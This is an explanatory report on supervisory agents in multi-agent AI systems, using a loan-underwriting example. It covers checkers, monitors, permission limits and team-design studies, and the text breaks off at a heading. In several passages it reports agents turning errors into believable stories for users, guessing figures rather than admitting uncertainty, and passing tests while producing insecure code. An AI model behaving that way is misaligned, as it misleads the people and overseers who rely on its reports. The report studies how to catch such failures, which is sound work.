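# Worker, service and supervisory agents in multi-agent AI systems, and how well agents check one another

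## What an agent is and why some agents supervise others

A multi-agent system is software in which two or more AI agents share a job and pass information to one another. Some of the agents do the job itself. Supervisory agents direct, watch or judge the others. In a lender's system, one agent might extract the income figures from an applicant's payslips, a second work out how much debt the applicant can carry, a third draft the decision, and a fourth compare the draft with the payslips before the letter goes out. The fourth is a supervisory agent, and so is any agent that hands out the parts. (Builders also sort agents by function, into worker, service and support agents, and a supervisory agent can turn up under any of those labels.)

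Writers disagree about what counts as an agent. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that some authors use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others reserve it for programs that use tools, make plans or control the order of their own steps. Weber adopts the broadest definition. A narrower one is more useful for discussing supervision, because a program that chooses its own steps can choose bad ones. This report therefore uses "agent" to mean a program built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools.

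A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a call that names a tool and supplies the details, such as which credit file to fetch or which calculation to run. Ordinary software around the model holds the credentials, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then writes another call or an answer. Engineers call this cycle the reason-and-act loop, and in Weber's description it runs until the model judges the task complete. Unless someone adds an outside check, the agent that did the work therefore also decides when the work is finished.

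Agents differ mostly in their prompts, which consist of standing instructions, context and the task. The underlying model is interchangeable. The payslip agent and the agent that checks it may well be the same model with different instructions, so the second may not be an independent check.

### One job from request to result

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working system that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources the user connects. In one test, the system had to find all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500 share index.

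A question like that goes first to a lead agent, or orchestrator, which is the agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The lead agent drafts a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the plan might otherwise be lost once the text exceeds the model's context window. This is the amount of text the model can hold at once, in this case 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The lead agent then creates worker agents, each of which carries out a defined part of the job. Each worker receives an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The workers search at the same time, adjust their queries as results come in, and send back what they find. The lead agent combines the findings and creates more workers if there are gaps. Once it has enough, a last agent goes through the report and the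 documents and links each claim to a place in a source, and the user receives the answer with these citations.

These agents communicate mostly in plain text. A lead agent sends instructions to workers, which send back findings, and both the instructions and the findings can be flawed. In early versions, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. When reporting findings, a worker condenses many pages into a short list, and a lead agent that receives only the list is unlikely to notice what the worker misread.

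The orchestrator can be a conventional program instead of an agent. In what Weber calls a workflow, the designers set the sequence in advance and the program gives each agent its data. A loan process with fixed stages could run this way.

The trace is the stored record of the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results. Anthropic's engineers added full tracing after users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information" and the engineers could not see why. A trace helps engineers distinguish between a bad search query, a poor source and a failing tool, which can all produce the same disappointing answer.

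### Why builders split jobs, and what goes wrong when they do

The team found the answer to the board-members question, but a single agent running its searches one after another did not. Each worker has its own context window, so a team can take in more text than one agent could. Working in parallel also saves time, up to 90% on Anthropic's complex queries. On the company's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Some of that gain probably comes from using more computation. On a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. The models date from 2025, so the exact gap is unlikely to hold for current ones, though the reasons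 for it should.

Specialisation can be another reason to use several agents. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that as a job grows, the skills it needs start to conflict inside a single agent, in its instructions, its use of context and its objectives. In lending, for example, an agent told both to help applicants complete their forms and to look for signs of fraud has conflicting instructions. Giving each task to a separate agent avoids this. But Anthropic advised against splitting a job where all the agents need the same context or where the parts depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding work as an example.

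When work is split among agents, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so an early mistake can carry forward. Suppose the payslip agent reads a yearly bonus as monthly pay. The second agent does its sums correctly on the wrong income, and the third writes a well-argued approval based on the result. Qi and colleagues describe the same pattern for invented facts, misrouted messages and wrong tool calls, which pass through successive rounds until their effects hide the original cause.

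Researchers who read traces find many such errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,430 traces in which agents failed to retrieve, interpret, share, verify or use evidence correctly. In 715, an agent did not get the evidence it needed, or attached it to the wrong person, relation or question. In 567, the answer relied on weak or fabricated support. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks used to write software. It confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but was insecure, and traced how a security omission at one stage carried over into later stages.

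Someone could catch the bonus mistake by reading the trace for one loan, but people can't stay attentive through thousands of traces. Qi and colleagues call the manual search for the responsible agent and the decisive step inefficient and unscalable. Privacy can also limit what people read. Anthropic's staff, for example, monitor patterns in how agents decide and interact, without monitoring the contents of individual conversations.

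So builders give part of the reading to other agents. Weber treats these supervisory agents as an add-on that, like logging in conventional software, a builder can attach to any design without altering it. Weber also leaves them out when counting the agent calls a task takes. This treatment is reasonable for a diagram, but less so for a budget or for a system in which the supervisory agent can block an action and so change what every later agent receives.

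### Supervisors before language models

The division between workers and supervisors is older than language models, and its clearest early statement comes from work on telephone exchanges. In his thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) set out the ideas behind Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson's computer science laboratory developed from the 1980s on. He assumed that large programs go into service with errors still in them, and looked for ways to keep the whole system running anyway.

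An Erlang system consists of many small processes that share nothing and communicate only by messages. Worker processes do jobs, and supervisor processes observe them. When a worker dies, its supervisor receives a message identifying the worker and the reason it died, then restarts it. The supervisor restarts only that worker if the workers are independent, but stops and restarts all of them if they depend on one another. Supervisors can also watch other supervisors, forming a supervision tree. When a task keeps failing, the system tries a simpler one. Armstrong liked this arrangement partly because it kept error handling out of the workers' code and partly because the same supervisor code could serve many applications. Ericsson's AXD301 switch, with more than a million lines of Erlang, used these principles.

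Programmers in this arrangement follow the slogan "let it crash". Armstrong's example is a small translator whose specification covers two commands, load and store. If the command "jump" arrives, the program should stop at once, because the specification gives no basis for choosing another response and a clean stop gives the supervisor something to act on. Armstrong complained that many programmers treated gaps in a specification as an opportunity for "creative guess-work". Duplicate machines protect against broken hardware, but they would not fix a bad guess. As Armstrong put it when announcing the thesis, replicating faulty software does not help at all.

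Research on multi-agent systems in the 1990s arrived at a similar division of labour, though its agents were autonomous programs without language models. Klein and Dellarocas (2000) observed in *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that most of the early work assumed agents would behave well. Staffan Hägg, who did not assume this, proposed adding "sentinel" agents that stood outside the work and watched for faults. He presented the idea at a workshop in Cairns in August 1996, whose papers Zhang and Lukose edited as *Multi-agent systems methodologies and applications* (1997). According to Kumar and Cohen's *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, a sentinel listened to the messages that agents broadcast and used timers to detect crashed agents and broken links. It also copied the other agents' models of the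 world and looked for inconsistencies. This went further than Erlang's supervisors, because an agent can run normally and still have its facts wrong.

Researchers quickly raised objections that still hold. Kumar and Cohen thought it unrealistic to analyse every message in systems as busy as their own. In *DARX*, Marin, Bertier and Sens liked the idea of sentinels but pointed out that the sentinels became bottlenecks and points of failure.

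Klein and Dellarocas studied a scheme in which agents bid for tasks, and two of the faults they listed need very different supervision. One is that an agent dies, and the remedy is to poll the agents regularly and reassign the work of any that do not respond. The other is that an agent wins every task with attractive bids and then returns nothing or wrong results. Polling does not detect wrong results, because the agent still answers every poll. Klein and Dellarocas proposed recording each agent's performance over time, which works only if somebody can tell that a result was wrong.

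### Crashes and plausible wrong answers

A wrong but plausible answer, unlike a crash, produces no signal. Armstrong acknowledged that the system running a program can detect an error only when the program raises an exception, a signal that it cannot continue. His remedy was to have programmers write requirements as explicit conditions that raise an exception when something breaks them. This works well for a requirement like "this function must finish within ten seconds" but is much harder for one like "this summary of the applicant's finances is fair".

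*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agent software, counted 71 crashes and 108 silent errors, in which the agent seemed to run normally but produced a fluent, incorrect result. In one silent error, OpenAI's coding agent Codex shortened its own history to save space, then wrote a new plan and waited for the user instead of continuing from its earlier edits. Conventional software also has silent errors, but agents differ, according to the study, in that the final response is often not enough to reveal the error, and the evidence may be in the tool log or deep in a long trace.

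Silent failures make up an even larger share in multi-agent systems. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems, classed 75.17% of failures as silent and 24.84% as explicit. Missing or underspecified output accounted for 47.61% and wrong facts for 27.66%. These two kinds of failure need different supervision. A simple completeness test ought to catch an empty field, but it would miss a wrong income figure because the field is filled.

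A language model can also hide an error that did produce a signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In the most dangerous kind, the model turned an error into a fluent, believable story for the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, and most of the incidents caused none of them to fail. A person looking at the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The record covers one system and one engineer, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere.

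Adding a second model does not by itself solve the problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another, for cases where the tool reports success and the reply is well formed but the number is wrong. An agent with no safeguard gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Adding a judge model that had no evidence of the fault lowered this to 71.7% if the judge could only advise and 70.8% if it could block. The agents tended to give a number whatever happened, another case of Armstrong's guess-work. After a warning, a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the result ranged from 0 to 59% across models. Without evidence of the fault, the same prompt had no effect.

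An Erlang supervisor needs no judgement because it either receives a message that a worker has died or doesn't. A checker, an agent that judges finished work or watches work in progress, must decide whether work that looks fine actually is, and it can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of real failures it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound work it flags. How much either rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of all work that is faulty before any check.

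*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* introduces SilentGuard, a safeguard that illustrates all three. At a 25% fault rate, SilentGuard cut the share of answers that were wrong from 24.6% to 3.3%, but agents using it answered only 67% of the tasks. They withheld answers on a third of the tasks when only about a quarter would have gone wrong, which suggests that some of the withheld answers were correct.

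## Assigning worker, service and support roles

*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar of the company Skan AI (2026), sorts agents into worker, service and support agents. Its running example is loan underwriting, in which a lender assesses an applicant's risk and decides whether to lend. Before the lender can measure how many bad loan files a checker lets through, it has to decide which agent does the checking, when that agent runs and what it can access. The paper offers a scheme for making these decisions.

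### The underwriting agents one by one

In the underwriting example, one worker agent extracts the applicant's data from the loan documents, another computes a preliminary credit score, and another drafts a risk assessment for later agents to validate and consolidate. Some workers, such as one that reads payslips, can be stateless, meaning that they handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Others, such as one that spends two weeks collecting missing documents from an applicant, must be stateful and track progress over several steps. An engineer can test a stateless worker by sending it the same payslip again, but this is harder with a stateful worker because its answer also depends on what it has stored.

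Service agents provide functions that other agents rely on during a job. Quality assurance agents verify the extracted data and check it against compliance requirements. The paper also lists compliance enforcement as a service, but in its example the quality assurance agents do this work. When data is missing or inconsistent, a diagnostic agent traces the problem to the responsible module and writes a structured error report. A healing agent can then rerun the failed extraction or reset the workflow to an earlier state. An upgrade scheduler agent handles new versions of the lender's credit-scoring model without disrupting applications already in progress.

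Support agents observe and analyse the system as a whole. Monitoring agents track decision times, drift in the risk model (a gradual loss of fit between the model and the applicants it scores) and the health of the loan portfolio for the orchestrator and human supervisors. Analytics agents study approval rates and compliance anomalies. Data agents keep the applicant datasets up to date, though they fit this group less well because they supply the data that workers read.

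### How the orchestration layer calls each kind

In this scheme, the orchestrator is a layer of several units. When an application arrives, the planning unit splits it into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and assigns the parts to workers. The policy unit attaches lending regulations and the institution's risk thresholds. The execution unit then runs the workers and has support agents collect telemetry, such as timings and error counts.

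The telemetry goes to a control unit, which determines what can run at the same time and can send verification or repair tasks to service agents. A state unit keeps logs and saves checkpoints to which a service agent can return the workflow. A knowledge unit supplies reference material such as regulations. Before the combined output enters the shared record, a quality and operations unit checks it against a schema, which specifies the required fields and their format. If something is wrong, this unit can also call service agents to diagnose or repair it.

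Workers therefore run on every application, with support agents alongside them, while service agents run when a unit of the orchestrator calls them. Adimulam and colleagues write only that the control unit "may" delegate verification, so the lender must decide whether the quality assurance agent checks every file or just those with unusual telemetry. Checking only the unusual files uses less compute, but it would probably miss most silent errors, which may not affect timings or error counts.

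### Supervision in several places

Supervision is not one box in this scheme. Quality assurance is a service, monitoring is support, and policy enforcement sits partly in the orchestrator.

Suppose again that the payslip agent reads a yearly bonus as monthly pay. The wrong figure passes the schema check, and the risk thresholds are unlikely to stop the loan because the inflated income makes the applicant look safer. A monitoring agent sees normal timings. An analytics agent might notice that approval rates have risen for applicants with bonuses, but only weeks later, after the lender has paid out the loan. Of the agents in the example, only quality assurance is likely to catch the error before the decision, and only if it checks the figure against the payslip, so a lender could fill every role in the scheme and still have just one check against this mistake.

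Dividing supervision also makes it easier to leave a rule unenforced. Adimulam and colleagues write in one place that the policy unit defines the constraints and works with the control unit to ensure that service agents enforce them, but elsewhere that the policy unit both defines and enforces them. If one team builds the policy unit and another builds the service agents, each could reasonably assume that the other's component will refuse a loan above the limit. For each rule, someone should name the one component that enforces it.

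The paper describes an architecture and does not test whether any of these checks work. Its case studies include agents that parse insurance applications with over 95% accuracy and a mortgage lender whose approvals became 20 times faster, but both figures come from a blog post and neither concerns a checker. The scheme is useful for finding jobs that nobody has been assigned, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent assigned to check will have a low miss rate.

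### Other names for the same jobs

In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list five generic roles. A leader sets goals, divides the work and settles conflicts between agents. Workers carry out the tasks. A critic verifies results, tests them for weaknesses and points out risks. A memory keeper maintains the team's long-term records, and a communication facilitator sets the rules for messages. The critic combines much of the work that Adimulam and colleagues assign to quality assurance and compliance agents, which makes it easier to see who checks results. But the list has no role for repairs or upgrades, and the leader also monitors the other agents' progress.

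The survey's finance roles follow the departments of a financial firm, with analysts, risk managers, traders and compliance officers. Two of these roles supervise, with risk managers monitoring the firm's exposure and compliance officers checking that it follows the rules. A lender may find these names easier to use with its staff, who already know what a compliance officer is allowed to stop.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the combination of orchestrator, worker and critic has become a de facto standard. In this design, the critic reviews the workers' output before the orchestrator accepts it. The critic is always a separate agent, because models tend to be biased when they grade their own output.

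The technology consultancy Gartner (2025) classifies only the supervisors, which it calls "guardian agents". Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the system runs. These categories show what a supervisor can do about a problem, which the labels "service" and "support" do not. The guardrail agents that Weber describes check other agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules and access rights and can block violations, so they would count as protectors.

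Most writers use "reviewer" for a supervisory agent that judges finished work and "monitor" for one that watches work in progress or reads a record of it. Either becomes a protector in Gartner's sense once it can block or alter an action. Vendors also use "guardian agent" as a product label. Gartner's February 2026 market guide to these products outlines what vendors offer but does not rate it, according to The Hacker News (2026). A buyer therefore still has to ask whether a given product reviews, monitors or protects.

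The table matches the agents in the loan system to the three sets of names. Some of the matches are approximate.

| Agent in the loan system | Worker, service or support | Generic role | Guardian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Outside the three groups | Leader | None |
| Payslip extraction agent | Worker | Worker | None |
| Quality assurance agent | Service | Critic | Reviewer |
| Compliance agent that can stop a loan | Service, with the policy unit | Critic | Protector |
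| Healing agent | Service | None | None |
| Monitoring agent | Support | Leader, in part | Monitor |
| Data agent | Support | Memory keeper, roughly | None |

### Four questions for sorting an agent

Unclear roles cause practical problems. In *Mozi*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their drug-discovery system with several others, including STELLA. In STELLA, the agent that developed solutions and the agent that created tools had overlapping jobs, and the system repeated the same web searches in different places. It was also unclear when an agent should use an existing tool and when to make a new one, and small models could get stuck in an endless loop of creating and testing tools.

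Whichever names a builder prefers, four questions sort most agents:

1. Does the agent change the product? In lending, the product is the loan file and the decision. An agent that writes a figure, a score or a sentence into the file is a worker for that part, whatever its name.
2. Do other agents call it? An agent that leaves the product alone and runs when the orchestrator or a worker needs it is a service agent. One that runs continuously, or on a schedule across many applications, is a support agent.
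3. Can it block or undo anything? If a quality assurance agent can only attach a note to a file, its false alarms cost little, but the loan can go ahead despite the note. If it can hold the file, it can stop a bad loan, and each false alarm delays a sound application.
4. To whom does it report? If the quality assurance agent sends its findings only to the payslip agent, the payslip agent can ignore them. The findings should go to the orchestrator or a person, with a copy in a record that the payslip agent cannot edit.

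The answers about the product and the calls determine an agent's label, while those about blocking and reporting show how useful its supervision is. The monitoring agent in the underwriting example does not work on loan files, runs continuously, and reports to the orchestrator and to people, so it is a support agent and a monitor. Since the example gives it no power to block anything, its warnings help only if the orchestrator or a person acts on them.

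### Hard cases

A healing agent that reruns a worker's step can be a service agent or a worker, depending on which agent produces the new result. The control unit calls it, as it would a service agent, but the rerun also changes the product by putting a new income figure into the loan file. If the healing agent just restarts the payslip agent, the payslip agent still produces the figure and the healing agent is still a service agent. If it rewrites the payslip agent's instructions or fills in the figure itself, it is doing a worker's job and needs the same checks as a worker. In both cases the quality assurance agent should see the new figure. The system also has to redo any score or draft that used the old one, much as Armstrong's supervisors restarted all the workers that depended on one another.

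Reruns also need a limit. Suppose the payslip agent gets half of 100 hard-to-read payslips wrong on any attempt, and the quality assurance agent accepts every correct figure but misses 20% of the wrong ones. After one attempt, 50 correct figures and 10 wrong ones have passed, and 40 rejected payslips await human review. If the healing agent reruns every rejected payslip until its figure passes, and each attempt is independent, about 83 correct figures and 17 wrong ones get through. One in six accepted figures is wrong in both cases, but with reruns the lender has 17 wrong figures in its files instead of 10, and no rejected payslips to alert staff that some were hard to read. If the agent misreads a payslip the same way every time, rerunning it is useless. Cao and colleagues saw a similar problem in their system, where an agent whose tool call failed tended to repeat the same call until progress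 stopped.

An orchestrator that also grades results is harder to classify. In Cao and colleagues' system, a supervisor plans the work and hands steps to workers. After each step, it decides whether it has enough information, needs to change the plan or should continue. Cao and colleagues built this check as a self-correction prompt rather than a separate critic. Any design that Weber would call planner-executor has something similar, since the planner keeps revising and delegating until it gets a satisfactory result.

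In terms of the four questions, such an orchestrator changes the product, because it assembles the final answer. It can reject a step and order another, and it reports only to the user. No other agent reviews its judgement, and if it misunderstands the request, it will probably judge the results by the same misunderstanding. As other safeguards, Cao and colleagues' system uses programs to validate the data passed between stages, and it stops at certain points so that an expert can approve a result, correct it or return to an earlier state.

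*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a different division of work in a system that improves a prompt by repeatedly editing it. Only the orchestrator can run evaluations, read or write files, and apply an approved edit. A critic diagnoses why the current prompt fails but may not suggest new wording, so that it cannot invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. An optimizer drafts the edit but cannot test or apply it, and an auditor grades the draft against a rubric. Because only the orchestrator can act, deterministic checks (ordinary code that gives the same answer every time) need to guard only the orchestrator.

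A lender could split the grading the same way. The orchestrator would run a program that recalculates the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and stops the application if the numbers don't match. A separate reviewer would judge whether the draft treats the applicant fairly, and the orchestrator could read that verdict but not change it.

The data agent counts as a support agent under the questions because it writes nothing in the loan file, cannot block a loan, and works in the background, but its importance is easy to underestimate. If it fails to update the data on applicants' existing debts, the scoring agent will use the old figures, the drafting agent will describe them as current, and a quality assurance agent that checks the draft against the same dataset will find no discrepancy. A monitoring agent might not notice a change either, because old data can look normal.

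So an agent should also count as changing the product if a worker relies on what it writes. For checking purposes, the lender should treat the data agent as a worker that contributes to every file. Each record needs a date and a source, and ordinary code can reject any record older than the lender's limit. The search tools in Cao and colleagues' system already return a source and version with each record. The quality assurance agent should also compare at least some figures with the original source, such as a fresh report from the credit bureau.

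### What each role may read and change

A role that exists only in an agent's instructions depends on the agent following them. Cao and colleagues enforce roles in code. Their system links each tool to the server that provides it and labels each server as search, computation or filesystem. In strict mode, which they use in production, a worker sees only the tools for its role. A research worker can query databases but cannot start docking, a computationally intensive simulation of how a molecule fits a protein. Permissive mode, which is for debugging, shows every tool to every worker.

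The search tools are read-only. The computation tools produce new files and use computing time, so they run with a limited budget, a fixed input format and a check on the results. An underwriting system could divide its tools the same way, giving the payslip agent read access to documents but no access to the tools that set a credit score or send a letter.

Cao and colleagues do not report a comparison of strict and permissive mode, so their results don't show how many errors the restriction prevents. With the larger of two Qwen models, their system got 33 of 54 classification tasks right, against 20 for Biomni, an earlier biomedical agent. But Cao and colleagues point out that such scores reflect both the model's own knowledge and the quality of the tools and orchestration.

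Granting access by whole categories of tools can also be too coarse. The filesystem server in their design both reads and writes files, although only in approved folders. *AC4A* (2026), which presents a framework for finer permissions, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event but usually has to let it read and alter all the others. Reading a loan file and changing it likewise need separate permissions.

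*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a builder can apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. In the loan system they would look like this:

- The list of tools. The payslip agent has no tool for sending letters.
- The single call. The scoring agent can contact the credit bureau during scoring and at no other time.
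- The details of the call. It can ask about this applicant only.
- The data that comes back. The system removes account numbers before the model sees the reply.
- Delegation. A worker that hands part of its task to a helper cannot give the helper more access than that part needs.

A supervisory agent usually needs to read more than the agent it checks, and change less. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the critic sees the worker's output and the goal specification. A critic that saw only these could not catch the misread bonus, because the evidence is in the payslip. The quality assurance agent therefore needs to read the payslip too, but it should not correct the figure itself, because no other agent would then have checked the correction. The limits for the underwriting agents could be as follows.

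| Agent | May read | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip extraction agent | One applicant's documents | The extracted fields | Scores and decisions |
| Quality assurance agent | Documents, extracted fields and the draft | Its findings, and a hold on the file | The fields and the draft |
| Diagnostic agent | Trace and error messages | Its error report | The loan file |
| Healing agent | Error report and checkpoints | Workflow state, with a limit on reruns | The trace and the findings |
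| Upgrade scheduler agent | Versions and test results | Software versions, after approval | Applicant data |
| Monitoring and analytics agents | Telemetry and combined results | Charts and alerts | Any loan file |
| Data agent | Outside data sources | New, dated versions of the dataset | Older versions |
| Orchestrator | Results and findings | Assignments and the assembled decision | The findings and the policy rules |

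The healing agent has limits because a reset could otherwise erase the evidence of what went wrong. The orchestrator's limits keep it from deleting an inconvenient finding.

Restrictions like these can greatly limit damage. *PRISM* (2026) addresses access for new agents, which have no history from which an administrator could work out what they need. The method varies which tools are available and observes whether the agent can still complete its task. This cut the permissions per role by 78.3% and reduced the "blast radius", a measure of how far damage can spread, from 100% under full access to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of their tasks under the restrictions. A lender trying this should also measure how many tasks its agents complete with full access, to see how much the restrictions reduce completion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise recommends measuring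 wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

A component outside the model should refuse the calls that an agent's role does not permit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent learns a role from a catalogue, and a router blocks any call to a tool outside the roles it has learned. An agent that has learned only the first-line customer support role cannot make an administrator's call, even if the user insists. If the conversation moves to another subject, the agent can learn a second role instead of handing the work to another specialist, which would take extra model sessions and messages. In a lending system, though, an agent that could learn both the extraction role and the quality assurance role could end up checking its own figures, so the catalogue would have to rule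 out that combination.

Checking a permissions table one row at a time is not enough, because permissions can combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this problem. Suppose an analytics agent can read every applicant's file and write notes, and a letter-writing agent can read those notes and send email outside the company. Each permission may look reasonable, but together they allow private data to leave the company. The table above guards against this by giving analytics agents combined results instead of individual files. Before launch, a builder can look for similar routes by tracing what each agent writes to every agent that reads it.

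Different agents also need different amounts of control. Gartner (2026) warned in May that uniform governance across AI agents would lead to failure. Strict approval makes sense for the agent that sends the decision letter but is unnecessary for one that draws charts. A supervisory agent's safety role does not justify lighter control, because a quality assurance agent that can hold files can stop the lender's business by mistake. IT Brew (2026) reported that Gartner advises monitoring guardian agents in real time and keeping tamper-proof, timestamped logs of them.

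## Deciding whether a team needs a supervisory agent

A supervisory agent costs money, takes time and makes mistakes of its own, so a builder should estimate how many failures it would prevent before adding one. Suppose that a job consists of n subtasks, that each goes wrong with probability p, and that a single remaining error spoils the job. Without any check, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Now give the team a hub, an orchestrator that sees every worker's result and finds and repairs a share d of the errors. Each subtask then leaves an error behind with probability p(1 − d), and the job fails with probability

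1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

If a loan file takes ten subtasks that each go wrong 5% of the time, a hub that catches 75% of the errors lowers the failure rate from about 40% to 12%. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives the formula behind these figures and applies it to three coding agents that each make an error 10% of the time. A reviewer that catches half of their errors lowers the failure rate of the merged code from 27.1% to 14.3%.

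The benefit depends heavily on the number of subtasks. The lender's hub prevents about 28 failures per 100 jobs when each job has ten subtasks, but fewer than four when each has one.

### Where the estimate is too hopeful

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the hub repairs every error it detects, and that false alarms do no harm. If one unclear lending rule misleads all ten workers on the same applications, their errors are not independent. In the extreme case, where all ten fail together or not at all, only 5% of jobs fail without a hub, so a hub has far fewer failures to prevent. A hub that runs on the same model as the workers may also miss their errors, which lowers d.

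Failed repairs and false alarms can change the result just as much. If the lender's hub still detects 75% of the errors but repairs only two-thirds of those, 22% of jobs fail instead of 12%. If it repairs them all but also changes 10% of the correct results, and 20% of those changes introduce an error, 27% of jobs fail.

The most uncertain number is d. In the study of silent API failures described earlier, the judge model that could block answers but had no evidence of the fault had a d of about 4%. A hub with the same d would leave the lender's failure rate at 39%.

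### A comparison of five team designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled test of these questions. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of five architectures and one of six benchmarks. The architectures are a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, several agents work in parallel without contact and a last step merges their results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers over several rounds and checks their results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and every architecture had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

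The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much it changed, in relative terms, with two of the team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | +57% | +81% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | −70% | −50% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | −35% | 0% |
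| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.522 | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |

Central coordination raised success on Finance Agent from 0.349 to 0.631 but lowered it on PlanCraft from 0.568 to 0.282. Across all six benchmarks it scored 0.463, almost the same as a single agent's 0.466. The last two rows cover only 20 tasks per configuration, so their smaller differences are weak evidence.

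The traces help explain the contrast. A financial question is easy to split among workers. One can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and did not search widely enough. In PlanCraft, each move changes the inventory that the next move depends on. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the grid and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third do the crafting.

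Central coordination also took an average of 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2, an overhead of 285%. Its effect on cost is less clear, because Kim and colleagues report equal token budgets and nearly equal success rates but less than a third as many successes per token. These figures are hard to reconcile, so builders should measure the cost in their own systems.

### How much of the gain came from checking

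The study varies coordination as a whole, so the 81% gain on Finance Agent can't be attributed to checking alone. A centrally coordinated team also differs from a single agent in how it plans, how many agents search and how they exchange messages. Independent teams gained 57% on the same benchmark without an orchestrator, so roughly 70% of the improvement was available just from having several agents work on the question. The orchestrator contributed to the rest by dividing and combining the work as well as checking it.

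The comparison between the two team designs is still useful to someone who has already decided to use a team. Central coordination did better than independent work on five of the six benchmarks. Even on PlanCraft, where a single agent beat both teams, the centrally coordinated team succeeded on 28% of tasks and the independent team on 17%.

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors. Teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent, where the structured numbers made checking easier. If d were 22.7% in the lender's example, the failure rate would be about 33%, much closer to the original 40% than to 12%.

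Central coordination reduced some errors more than others. The rate at which agents left out facts they had already established fell by 66.8%, and the rate of contradictions fell by 36.4%. Numerical drift, in which rounding or unit mistakes put a figure more than 5% off the correct value, fell by only 24%, so a lender has reason to have ordinary code check the arithmetic.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts the success rate from properties of the AI model, the task and the team. In the regression, adding agents helps less as the single agent's success rate rises. A plausible explanation is that a strong single agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while coordination adds work to every task, including those that one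 agent would have got right.

The exact threshold is less certain. The term behind it looked significant at first (p = 0.004, below the usual cutoff of 0.05), but p rose to 0.105 after Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark. They still treat the threshold as their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor on its own. That result shows only that systems score higher on tasks where one agent already does well, not that extra agents help less on those tasks.

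A low score also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. The single agent scored below the threshold on both BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, yet central coordination didn't improve performance on one and reduced it by 19% on the other. The regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held back to test it. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

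The threshold concerns whether a team would beat a single agent. A lender's agent that gets 60% of loan files right is above it but nowhere near good enough to use unchecked.

### Two figures that people misread

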